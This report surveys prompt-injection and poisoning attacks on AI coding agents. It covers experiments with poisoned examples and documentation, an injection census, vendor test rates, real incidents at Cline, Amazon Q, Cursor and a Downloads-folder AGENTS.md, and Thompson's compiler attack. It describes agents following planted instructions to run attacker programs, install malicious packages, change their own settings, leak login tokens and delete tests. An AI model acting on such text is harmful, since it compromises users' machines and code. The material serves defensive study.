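*MaPPing Your Model* (Heibel and Lowd, 2024) is an early test of direct instructions. The attacker controls a passage of under 500 characters in the model's prompt. Heibel and Lowd expected such a passage to arrive through a retrieved document, a malicious tool or altered standing instructions, but they tested it by placing it directly in the user's message. The test therefore had no search step, and nothing in the prompt indicated that someone other than the user had written the passage.

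They tested seven models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which were among the strongest at the time, on 164 short Python exercises that come with tests. The passage contained a request for one of three flaws: a random number generator that always starts from the same value, which makes values meant to be secret predictable; code that prints details of the system; or a memory leak that eventually exhausts the computer's memory. Heibel and Lowd counted how often the flaw appeared and, separately, how often the code passed its tests.

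Five of the seven models added each of the three flaws more than 95% of the time. The lowest rate was 63.6%, for GPT-3.5 on the memory leak, largely because it tended to write only half of the flaw. The code mostly still worked. GPT-4o passed 87.9% of the tests with no attack, and 88.3%, 88.6% and 80.9% with the three flaws.

A second test used 16 scenarios covering eight common kinds of vulnerability, with an instruction written for each. Every model produced the intended flaw in at least 75% of the scenarios, and GPT-4o did so in all of them. Each model had only one attempt per scenario, and nobody checked whether this code worked.

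Heibel and Lowd concluded that the most capable models were the most at risk. The two exceptions on the Python exercises, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, were indeed weak models, but the other five were too close to 100% for the experiment to rank them reliably. Heibel and Lowd tested no defences, but they recommended limiting retrieval to trusted sources as far as possible and checking the finished code with static analysis and human review.

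These models are long out of date, and laboratories now train models to give less weight to instructions that arrive through tools. The 2024 rates are best read as rates for a model that treats the passage as if its user had written it.

### A flawed example that the model copies

That training may not help much against a bad example, because the example contains no instruction for the model to distrust. In the CodePoisonRAG experiment, the attacker can publish code in a public repository or dataset that somebody later adds to an index, but cannot see or query the victim's system. The attacker guesses which tasks programmers will ask for and supplies one poisoned example per task.

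Gadey and colleagues added 85 poisoned examples to 12,053 clean ones, making up 0.7% of the index. The poisoned examples covered ten kinds of flaw in Java and C. Three fairly small open models then wrote code for the matching requests, and a larger model, GLM-5.1, judged whether the code contained the chosen flaw. An attack counted as a success only if the poisoned example was among the three the model received and the finished code contained the flaw.

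Without a defence, the search selected the poisoned example all 85 times. The researchers then tried a defence called CodeGuarder, which looks up advice on relevant kinds of vulnerability and adds it to the prompt.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
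| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

CodeGuarder rarely keeps the bad example out of the prompt. The model receives the example and the advice together, and often follows the example.

Some of these flaws would have appeared without poisoning. When the researchers replaced each poisoned example with its clean original, Code Llama still wrote the flaw in 25 of the 85 cases. Poisoning therefore roughly tripled the rate of flaws, and even with CodeGuarder the rate was more than double that with clean examples. Most of the effect came from the code in the poisoned examples, since 77 attacks still succeeded after the researchers removed the misleading comments.

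Code Llama produced SQL injection vulnerabilities in nine of ten cases when given poisoned examples, compared with two of ten when given clean ones. Hostile bug reports almost never produced them. The two results are hard to compare because Code Llama is much weaker than the models in the bug-report study, and all ten of its tasks involved a database. Still, a model that rarely writes a dangerous query on request may copy one from an example.

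The rates also depend on the judge. GLM-5.1 found the flaw in 68 of Qwen's 85 undefended answers, while a second, smaller model found it in all 85. The main test also used only tasks that the attacker had anticipated. Rewording the requests made almost no difference, but the attack mostly failed at the search step on 50 programming tasks with no matching example. The search selected poisoned code for only eight of them, and six of those eight answers were flawed, an overall rate of 12%.

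The models in that experiment answered in one go, without running tests or exploring a project as an agent would. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, by asking them to complete third-party Python files that an attacker had altered. The files contained neither an instruction nor a flaw, but the completed code contained the attacker's chosen flaw in 22.5% to 56.0% of attempts, depending on the agent.

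All six agents in that comparison ran the same mid-sized open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, so the figures for Claude Code and Codex don't measure Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models. Chang and colleagues had also selected files whose original versions never led to the flaw in ten attempts, so the starting rate was zero. Randomly altered files are a fairer baseline, and they led to the flaw in 5.6% to 20.0% of attempts. Targeted alterations led to it more often than random ones with every agent.

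A security reminder in the prompt did not reliably prevent the flaws. Seven analysis tools, three of them based on AI, reported none of the targeted weaknesses in the altered files because the files themselves contained no vulnerabilities. Scanning what an agent reads would miss this kind of attack, so any check has to examine the code it writes.

### A recommendation of a malicious package

Sometimes the agent's own code is fine but the packages it imports are dangerous. Anyone can upload a package to a public registry such as PyPI, the main source of Python packages. A malicious package normally attracts few users because nobody has heard of it. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested whether poisoned documentation could get models to recommend one.

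Ye and colleagues tested 21 package names, some invented and some belonging to real malicious packages, on six models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic. Their attacker could add documents to an index but not change or delete existing ones, and didn't know what programmers would ask. They measured the share of programming questions for which the model's code imported the attacker's chosen package, not counting mentions in comments or explanations. The table gives simple averages of their published rates.

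| Model | Python (12 names) | Rust (5 names) | JavaScript (4 names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 41% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 68% | 12% |

Success rates exceeded 50% in only 12 of the 126 combinations of model and package name, although the paper's summary gives rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib, which draws charts. The highest rate was 95.9%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Rust package. For the matplotlib imitation, GPT-4o mini reached 67.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 3.2%.

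Ye and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on documents when its training included little about the subject. The number of poisoned documents that the search retrieves also matters. In JavaScript, only about two of the ten documents that reached the model were poisoned, compared with about four to nine in the other languages. The models imported one package in 20% to 53% of answers even though its name included the word "malware".

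The poisoned documents made up between 0.02% and 2.8% of the index. In one test, the attack started to work at 0.01%. These percentages don't apply to the web, which is vastly larger than the researchers' collection and is searched with more elaborate methods.

As a defence, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to look for suspicious content in the retrieved documents, the complete prompt or the finished answer, and it caught some attacks. Checking the complete prompt worked better than checking the answer, but it takes more computation because the prompt is much longer. The researchers also considered, but didn't test, an allowlist of approved packages. They worried that it would entrench the few packages that models already favour, though a firm with customer data to protect might be willing to accept that.

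Ordinary code scanning would not have caught the attack. For the three imitation packages the researchers checked, standard tools found no significant difference in security or quality between code written from poisoned documents and code written from clean ones, because the malicious code is inside the package and the scanners examined only the code that imports it.

The experiment stopped at the import statement and didn't measure whether anyone installed the package. A chatbot's user has to install it themselves, but a coding agent can do so on its own, as the commercial agents in IssueTrojanBench usually did. Ye and colleagues say their attack also worked on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but they give no success rate for either.

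### What limits the effect

A defence against poisoned text must block hostile instructions while leaving the agent able to use the legitimate text around them. *RepoGuardBench* measures both with 94 repair tasks, in which an agent must fix a bug in a project that contains hostile instructions. Its main experiment covers 2,340 runs with four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and eight lightweight defences. Some defences work on the text the model reads, and others on the actions it tries to take.

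The two approaches failed in different ways. None of the five main defences was statistically clearly the best at keeping agents able to repair code, so developers can't use these results to choose a low-overhead defence that works without reducing working repairs.

Larger models attempted the unsafe action much more often. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never attempted it, perhaps because it was too weak to carry out the instruction. The rate rose to 22% at 3 billion parameters, 58% at 7 billion and 83% at 14 billion. This trend comes from a single family of older models, and it doesn't show that today's largest models are even worse.

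With a strict sandbox, only 2.1% of attacks were completed. Most of those consisted of deleting tests. The sandbox allows this because test files are inside the workspace, but the project loses a check that might have caught a later flaw.

An attack's success also depends on the task the user sets. *Beyond the Payload* tested Codex against an attack meant to steal a secret stored on the machine. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests and in 24.9% when the user asked it to install and build the project. The first figure is 5.3 times the rate for bug fixes, although the paper reports a difference of up to 4.5-fold.

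In a closer comparison, the agent read the hostile file less often when running tests than when building, in 72.3% of runs compared with 86.4%, so exposure to the file doesn't explain the gap between the two tasks. The agent also warned the user much less often when running tests, in 8.2% of runs compared with 30.9%. The researchers think that an agent inspects configuration files when setting up a project but treats test files as tools to run. The two tasks differed in the same direction with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in another agent called OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, which was the most resistant.

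Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the hostile code had run. Agents in the experiment could act without asking permission, so a user who had to approve each command might have stopped some of the attacks.

The tasks could rank quite differently by risk when flaws are planted. Running tests involves writing little new code. Bug fixes and new features were the safest tasks in this study, but they require an agent to write code that a bad example could influence.

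### How common injected text is on the web

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the poisoned text themselves. To find out how much already exists on the web, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other innocent uses, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the crawl.

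Most of this text came from the sites' own operators, who accounted for 80.6% of the injections. Visitors' comments and posts accounted for 1.8%. With further examples from two other search services, the researchers had 15,387 injections to sort by purpose, and some had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
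| Protecting personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replacing the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

None of the categories covers planting flaws in code. The injections were aimed mainly at web scrapers and search engines, along with customer-support and recruitment systems. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance with them peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading a page as plain text. When the page's structure was kept, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

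This is reassuring only about text that tells a model to drop its instructions. A search for typical phrases finds such text, but it can miss a vulnerable code example or a recommendation of a bad package, because neither needs those phrases. The census of hidden text on GitHub has the same limitation. Ye and colleagues knew of no real attack like theirs in 2025, though it isn't clear that anyone had searched for one systematically.

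### What current models resist

AI companies publish their own tests of prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 includes a test on coding tasks in which attackers adapt their text and get 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to a summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next release, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

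OpenAI reports separate figures for direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. In an indirect attack, the hostile text arrives through a tool, as fetched content does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from an August 2026 update. Direct attacks on Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, worked about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna.

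Sol's robustness also varied with the type of tool. In the original June card, it scored a perfect 1.000 for connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 for function calling, in which the model calls programs that a developer provides. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, points out that agents do most of their work through function calling.

These rates are far below those in most of the experiments above, but the companies' tests differ too much to support a ranking of Claude against GPT. TechRepublic also notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a real breach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of its alignment tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to injection tests.

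Fixed tests also go out of date. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to generate new attacks, along with the files and websites needed to run them, for less than 10 cents per successful attack. Across the 330 cases it produced, attacks succeeded more than half the time against most combinations of seven agent programs and four leading models. The combinations that resisted more attacks lost a good deal of their usefulness. Many of the cases target the saved memory and settings of personal assistants, so the success rate doesn't apply to a coding agent fixing one bug. The results do show how much a low attack success rate can depend on which attacks the testers thought of.

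For agent-written code, the bigger omission is that the companies' injection tests measure only whether a model follows a planted instruction. A flawed example contains no instruction, so a model could pass every one of these tests and still copy the unsafe query into the customer lookup.

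## Cline and Amazon Q: tampered releases of coding tools

Companies and researchers have published detailed accounts of four real attacks on coding agents and their users between July 2025 and October 2026. In three, an outsider got malicious code or instructions into a released version of a coding tool. In the fourth, a file on someone's computer contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package. None of the four attacks used hostile text to make an agent write a vulnerability that its project then released, which is what the experiments measured.

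### An issue title and Cline's publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers use as a code editor extension or as a separate command-line program. Its makers have announced 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added an automated job that started another agent, Claude Opus 4.5, whenever someone opened an issue on Cline's GitHub page. The agent read the issue and wrote a first response.

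The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed within days that this put Cline's releases at risk, and later explained why in *Clinejection* (2026). Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on the machine that handled the job. The maintainers had limited what the job could do to the project itself, and the only secret within the agent's direct reach was the key for using Claude. But Khan found an indirect route to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software:

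1. The attacker opens an issue, and the agent follows an instruction in the title and runs the attacker's program.
2. That program replaces files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's automated jobs share.
3. The job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files, which run the attacker's code and copy the publishing credentials.
4. The attacker uses the credentials to publish a release.

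The cache connected a job that strangers could influence to one that held valuable secrets. As in the sandbox escapes that Pillar Security reported, the attacker's files would do damage when a more trusted program used them. Cline's ordinary release job did not use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly job's credentials could also publish ordinary releases. The editor marketplaces tie a credential to a publisher, not to one product. npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, ties it to a package, and Cline used the same package for nightly and ordinary releases.

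Khan tested the first stage on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted program every time. Khan doesn't give the number of attempts.

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026, tried to reach Cline again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes of the disclosure, according to its post-mortem, quoted in the link collection skybrian-links. The attack route had been open for 50 days, 39 of them after Khan's first report.

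Somebody else had probably found it by then. Khan saw in Cline's public logs that nightly release jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested an altered cache. On 10 February, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered the next day that it had revoked all its publishing credentials and had checked every release from the 50 days without finding an unauthorised one.

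The check of past releases may well have been right, but the exposed npm credential still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong one. Its staff had looked at an npm page that showed no active credentials, even though the exposed one was still active.

On 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program without authorization. According to Cline's advisory in the public vulnerability database OSV, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), installing the package also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI assistant, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

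Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reports that the release was downloaded about 4,000 times. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged it at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication, but the package stayed available for almost eight more hours.

The rest of the package was identical to the previous version, and the editor extensions were unaffected. Cline called the addition benign, and its advisory has a severity rating of "low". But BeyondMachines, which reports on security incidents, calls it a persistent backdoor because OpenClaw keeps a program with broad permissions running in the background. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The outcome was mild because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw and not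 a program that stole passwords, which the same credential would have allowed just as easily.

Cline had told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the npm credential could publish without going through Cline's release process. Cline has since removed the jobs in which an agent read issues and patches, stopped its publishing jobs from using the shared cache, and changed how it publishes to npm. GitHub now authenticates the release job, and each package carries a signed record of where it came from and how it was produced. The tampered release had no such record, which BeyondMachines says helped monitors notice it. Khan also recommends that an agent handling issues be allowed to read files and use a few GitHub functions, but not to run arbitrary commands or edit anything.

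Cline confirmed the weakness, the exposed credential and the unauthorised release, but nobody has shown publicly that the thief got in through an issue title. Khan calls it the most obvious path, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited it. Even if Khan is right, the agent only ran a program and wrote none of the code in the tampered release.

### Instructions for the user's own agent in Amazon Q

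Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. TechRadar reported in *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* that on 13 July 2025 an outsider added malicious code containing a prompt to the public repository of the assistant's extension for VS Code, Microsoft's editor. The extension had nearly a million installs at the time.

The outsider had used a GitHub access token from the project's build system. In *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS admits that this token was "inappropriately scoped", meaning it allowed more than the build system needed. It let the attacker change the source code, and the automated release process included the change in version 1.84.0. AWS doesn't explain in the bulletin how the attacker obtained the token.

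The planted code ran when the extension started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to the public vulnerability entry on stack.watch, *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0* (2025). TechRadar describes its purpose as wiping data. So the attacker planned to ask an agent already installed on the victim's computer, in ordinary language, to delete the files, rather than writing a program to delete them directly.

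The Amazon Q attack failed because the attacker made a syntax error, not because a review or security control stopped it. The error prevented the call to the agent from going through, and AWS concluded that the code changed nothing in its services or its customers' systems. Even a correct call might not have caused serious damage, since the model could have refused to wipe a disk or a user's permission settings could have blocked the commands. AWS reports no test of what would have happened.

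AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0. Installed copies of 1.84.0 still contain the code, so AWS told users to stop using them. The bulletin appeared on 23 July, ten days after the malicious change. AWS didn't say how many people installed 1.84.0 or when it came out, so the exposure time is less clear than in Cline's case.

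AWS first described the incident that day as an attempted "potentially unapproved code modification" and said that it had affected no end users. By the revision of 25 July, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code had shipped with the extension. AWS said in both versions that nobody had suffered damage, but it told users only in the later one that they might have the attacker's code on their machines.

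### A tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor estimates in its *Security notice* that this affected at most 5,000 users. It first listed one malicious version, 2.1.313, and added 2.1.312 a day later.

The extension ran its malicious code as soon as it loaded. It sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the user's email address and the names of certain settings, though not their values. It also tried to let the attacker log in remotely, but this failed on most machines because the extension lacked the necessary administrator rights. Cursor also found errors in the attacker's code, which helped limit the damage, as the attacker's coding errors had in the Amazon Q case.

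Cursor removed the extension, temporarily shut down the whole marketplace, replaced its keys and got the attacker's server taken offline. Removing or updating the extension could leave the attacker's login key and background scripts in place, so Cursor published clean-up tools and advised users to replace any credentials that an attacker could have reached from the machine.

The malicious copy appeared under Anthropic's verified account. An Anthropic employee wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload it, and that neither Anthropic's systems nor its employees' laptops had been compromised. As of 2 November, neither company had explained how it happened, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), published by the anoni.net community. Because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, many users would have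 had no opportunity to check the new version before it ran.

This was ordinary malware inside a coding tool, not prompt injection, so a model that resisted every hostile instruction wouldn't have stopped it. Claude Code's sandbox wouldn't have contained it either, because the sandbox limits the commands the agent runs, and an extension runs with the editor's permissions.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

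A week earlier, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever Security had published *Markdown Is the New Executable*, about an attacker's AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers often put a text file with this name in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work there, and Codex reads it automatically. The attacker's file contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings and install function-color, an npm package from a malicious campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

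Forever Security's software blocked the installation, and npm has since removed the package. Nobody knew how the file had got into the folder.

When the researchers tried the attack themselves, Codex ran the planted program in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the attacker's program (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). Codex follows a planted instruction file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in unrelated projects would also run the attacker's program.

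Weizman and Samet wrote a different file for Claude Code. About half the time, it led the agent to send its traffic, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Since the two files contained instructions to do different things, the rates don't show which agent is safer, although the researchers found Claude much harder to fool.

Forever Security overstates its case when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing what its makers intended. A maker could give a folder of files from the web less trust than a project folder, or require a person's approval before an agent changes its own settings. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance already recommends blocking such changes altogether, which would have stopped the attack's first step. Forever Security estimates that about half its customers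 run an agent in a Downloads folder, but it also sells protection against this kind of attack.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a related problem from August 2026. Researchers found documentation on 120 domains that pointed agents to unregistered names. An attacker could claim one of these names and get an agent to install the attacker's code.

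### What the attackers corrupted

| Incident | Agent's instructions | Credentials | Package or release | Code an agent wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably, through an issue title | Stolen npm credential | Tampered command-line program | No |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Attempted, but the call to the agent failed | Misused GitHub token | Tampered extension | No |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | No | Cause undisclosed | Tampered extension | No |
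| Downloads folder, October 2026 | Yes, through an instruction file | None reported stolen | Malicious package, blocked before installation | No |

The last column has the same answer in every row. Where injected text reached a working agent, it got the agent to run or install something. Attackers can profit from a hijacked agent much more quickly this way than by planting a flaw, because they can use a stolen credential immediately. A planted flaw first has to get through review and reach a release, and the attacker then has to find a system that uses it. Most of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub had similar aims.

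Many of the weaknesses exploited at Cline and Amazon were also older than coding agents. Khan points out that prompt injection, cache tampering and credential theft were well-documented techniques, and that the new danger came from combining them. The attacker at Amazon needed only a token with too much access to tamper with the release, and could have done it without an agent. Firms can fix such weaknesses without making models better at resisting hostile text.

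Someone who controls an agent's extension or settings could still damage a user's code by altering every patch the agent produces, in every project the user opens. The effects that Cursor and Cline listed don't include changes to users' source code, and the code planted in Amazon Q failed to call the agent.

### Why a planted vulnerability would be hard to recognise

These four incidents don't rule out the possibility that an outsider has got an agent to write a vulnerability that shipped. They were discovered because the attackers left traces that people and monitoring software already checked for. Cline's tampered package had a new installation step and lacked its usual signed record. The Claude Code extension contacted an unfamiliar server and added a login key. In the Downloads case, the package was already on a list of known malware.

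The unsafe query in the customer lookup would leave none of these traces. The normal release process would publish it under the right account with a valid signature, and nothing unusual would happen on anyone's computer until somebody exploited it. StepSecurity's monitor flagged the Cline release in 14 minutes, but that release was unusual in ways a monitor could detect.

Anyone who did discover the flaw would probably take it for an honest mistake, and would usually be right. Suppose projects accept 10,000 agent-written patches, 10 of them prompted by hostile issues. If 5% of the ordinary patches are vulnerable and 40% of the attacks succeed, roughly the average rates in Peng's experiments, there will be about 500 accidental vulnerabilities and 4 planted ones, so attackers would be responsible for fewer than 1 in 100. The share of hostile issues is hypothetical, and real projects would reject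 some of the patches, but a developer fixing a vulnerability has little reason to start by suspecting the documentation.

The developer might also have no evidence to investigate. A project's version history records what changed and who submitted it, but not normally every page the agent read beforehand. The agent's own log may be on a contractor's laptop, or gone. An attacker can edit or delete a web page after the agent has read it. Public vulnerability records don't supply the missing information, since they are meant to tell users which versions are affected and how to fix them. Cline's entry in OSV lists the versions, severity and remedy, and a similar entry for a planted query wouldn't show that an agent had read something hostile.

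Even a complete log could show only that the agent read a bad example and then wrote similar code. The agent might have written the same code anyway, as Code Llama sometimes did in the CodePoisonRAG experiment. To make a convincing case that the example caused the flaw, an investigator would need to run the same model on the same task many times, with and without the suspect text, and compare how often the flaw appeared. The company that made the model might have withdrawn it by the time anyone found the vulnerability.

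## Thompson's compiler: clean source, compromised program

The unsafe query in the customer lookup would be hard to trace to an outsider, but anyone who opened the right file could read it. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that reading the source code would not reveal. A compromised programming tool adds a secret way into a program, while all the source code, including the tool's own, stays clean.

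### What a compiler does

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C. A processor can't run that text directly, so a compiler translates it into an executable, also called a binary, which contains instructions the processor can carry out.

Reviewers read the source but users run the executable, so a review is useful only if the two correspond. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) defines an executable as corresponding to its source if it always behaves as the source specifies, provided the system it runs on works correctly.

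A compiler is also an executable with its own source code, often written in the language the compiler translates. The C compiler in Thompson's lecture is written in C, so its developers have to compile each new version with a compiler they already have.

### The three stages of the lecture

Thompson begins with the college puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. One solution stores a description of the program inside it as data and prints that description twice, once as data and once as code. Thompson's argument relies on the facts that another program can write such a program and that it can carry any amount of extra material, which it also copies.

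The second stage shows that a compiler can contain information missing from its source. C programmers write `\n` for a new line. The compiler's source in effect defines `\n` as `\n`, without giving the character's number. This works because the older compiler that translates the source already contains the number.

Suppose the developers want to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. The old compiler would reject source that used it, so they write the character's number, 11, into the source once, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with `\v`. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler they build this way will contain it.

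In the third stage, Thompson adds a check to the compiler's source that detects the Unix login program. The compiler then translates that program into a version that accepts either the user's real password or one that Thompson knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice the addition, so Thompson adds a second check that detects the compiler's own source. When the compiler translates a clean copy of that source, it inserts both additions into the new compiler, using the self-copying method from the first stage. Thompson needs to compile the altered source only once and can then delete the additions.

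| Step | Compiler source | Compiler in use | Login source | Login program in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Thompson compiles the altered compiler and installs it | Altered | Compromised | Clean | Clean |
| Thompson restores the compiler's original source | Clean | Compromised | Clean | Clean |
| Someone recompiles the login program | Clean | Compromised | Clean | Accepts Thompson's password |
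| Someone recompiles the compiler | Clean | Compromised | Clean | Accepts Thompson's password |

Recompiling from clean source normally replaces a tampered executable with a clean one, but Thompson's compiler inserts the malicious code again. Thompson concludes that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". The same attack could use any program that handles other programs, or even the processor's built-in code.

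Thompson did build the compromised compiler, and according to Wheeler used it against another group at Bell Labs. The compiler also tampered with the disassembler, a tool for inspecting executables, to hide the change. Wheeler writes that nobody noticed, but *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, reports that someone in another department saw the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

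### The Air Force review of Multics

Thompson credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers for the reference. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, identify it as their own security review of Multics, an operating system that many people could use at once. The US Air Force published the review in 1974.

The review described trap doors, hidden ways into a system, that an attacker could add to Multics executables. Customers could remove them by recompiling from source, unless the compiler was compromised too. Multics developers had written most of the system's core in the language PL/I, along with the PL/I compiler itself. A compromised compiler could therefore add trap doors to Multics and reinsert its own malicious code whenever someone recompiled the compiler. Karger and Schell proposed this attack, and Thompson later carried it out on Unix.

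They did plant a simpler trap door, altered to be harmless, in the development copy of Multics at MIT. Honeywell, the manufacturer, unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Although the review hinted at it, nobody found the trap door until about a year after the review appeared, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

### Diverse double-compiling

In a short 1998 post, Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect Thompson's attack. Wheeler developed it into a method called diverse double-compiling and proved that it works under stated assumptions.

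Simpler checks fail. Compilers are too large for people to compare their executables with the source by hand. Compiling the source with a second compiler and comparing the two executables doesn't work either, because two sound compilers normally produce different instructions from the same source, and no general procedure can decide whether two different executables always behave alike.

Wheeler's method uses a second compiler but avoids that problem. Call the suspect compiler A and the second, independent compiler T. Suppose A's developers say they made A by compiling its source with an earlier copy built from the same source. The check has three steps:

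1. Compile A's source with T. Call the result A1.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with A1. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with A, bit by bit.

A1 will almost certainly differ from A, because T produced it. But if T works correctly, A1 behaves as A's source specifies. Wheeler illustrates this with a program that prints the result of 2+2. Two compilers turn it into different executables, but both executables print 4. In the same way, A1 and the earlier copy of A should produce identical output when they compile the same source. A1's output is A2, and the earlier copy's output is A.

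If A contains Thompson's additions, T has no reason to put them into A1. A1 is therefore clean, as is A2, and the comparison with A fails. To escape detection, an attacker would have to compromise T as well, and every other compiler that someone might use for the check. (If a different compiler made A, T compiles that compiler's source in the first step.)

Using T only to check the other compiler forces an attacker to compromise both. If people used T for everything, an attacker would have to compromise only T, which may also be slow or lack features that people need.

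The method depends on several assumptions:

- Nothing in T, or in the other tools and machines used for the check, changes the result. T may be malicious in other ways, as long as that doesn't affect this test.
- T interprets A's source as A's developers intended, including any non-standard features of the language.
- A's source describes a deterministic compiler, meaning one that always produces the same output from the same input.
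- The tester has the right source and the actual executable under suspicion.

Wheeler recommends first checking whether A can reproduce itself from its own source. A compromised compiler can pass this test, but a failure shows that the tester doesn't control all the inputs. Wheeler found that failures were common because many organisations don't record everything they need to repeat a build.

Wheeler tried the full method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small compiler with a deliberate Thompson-style corruption. The method detected the corruption.

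A match shows that A corresponds to its source, provided the assumptions hold. The source itself may still be unsafe, because if an attacker puts a flaw openly into it, T will translate the flaw faithfully and the outputs will still match. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since a bug in T or a date stored in the executable can also cause one.

### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

Ordinary software can be checked in the same way. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files, bit for bit. If an attacker has taken over a company's build server, as happened at SolarWinds, an independent rebuild can reveal that the released program doesn't match its source. A signed build record can't by itself show whether the two match if the attacker controls the system that produces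 the record.

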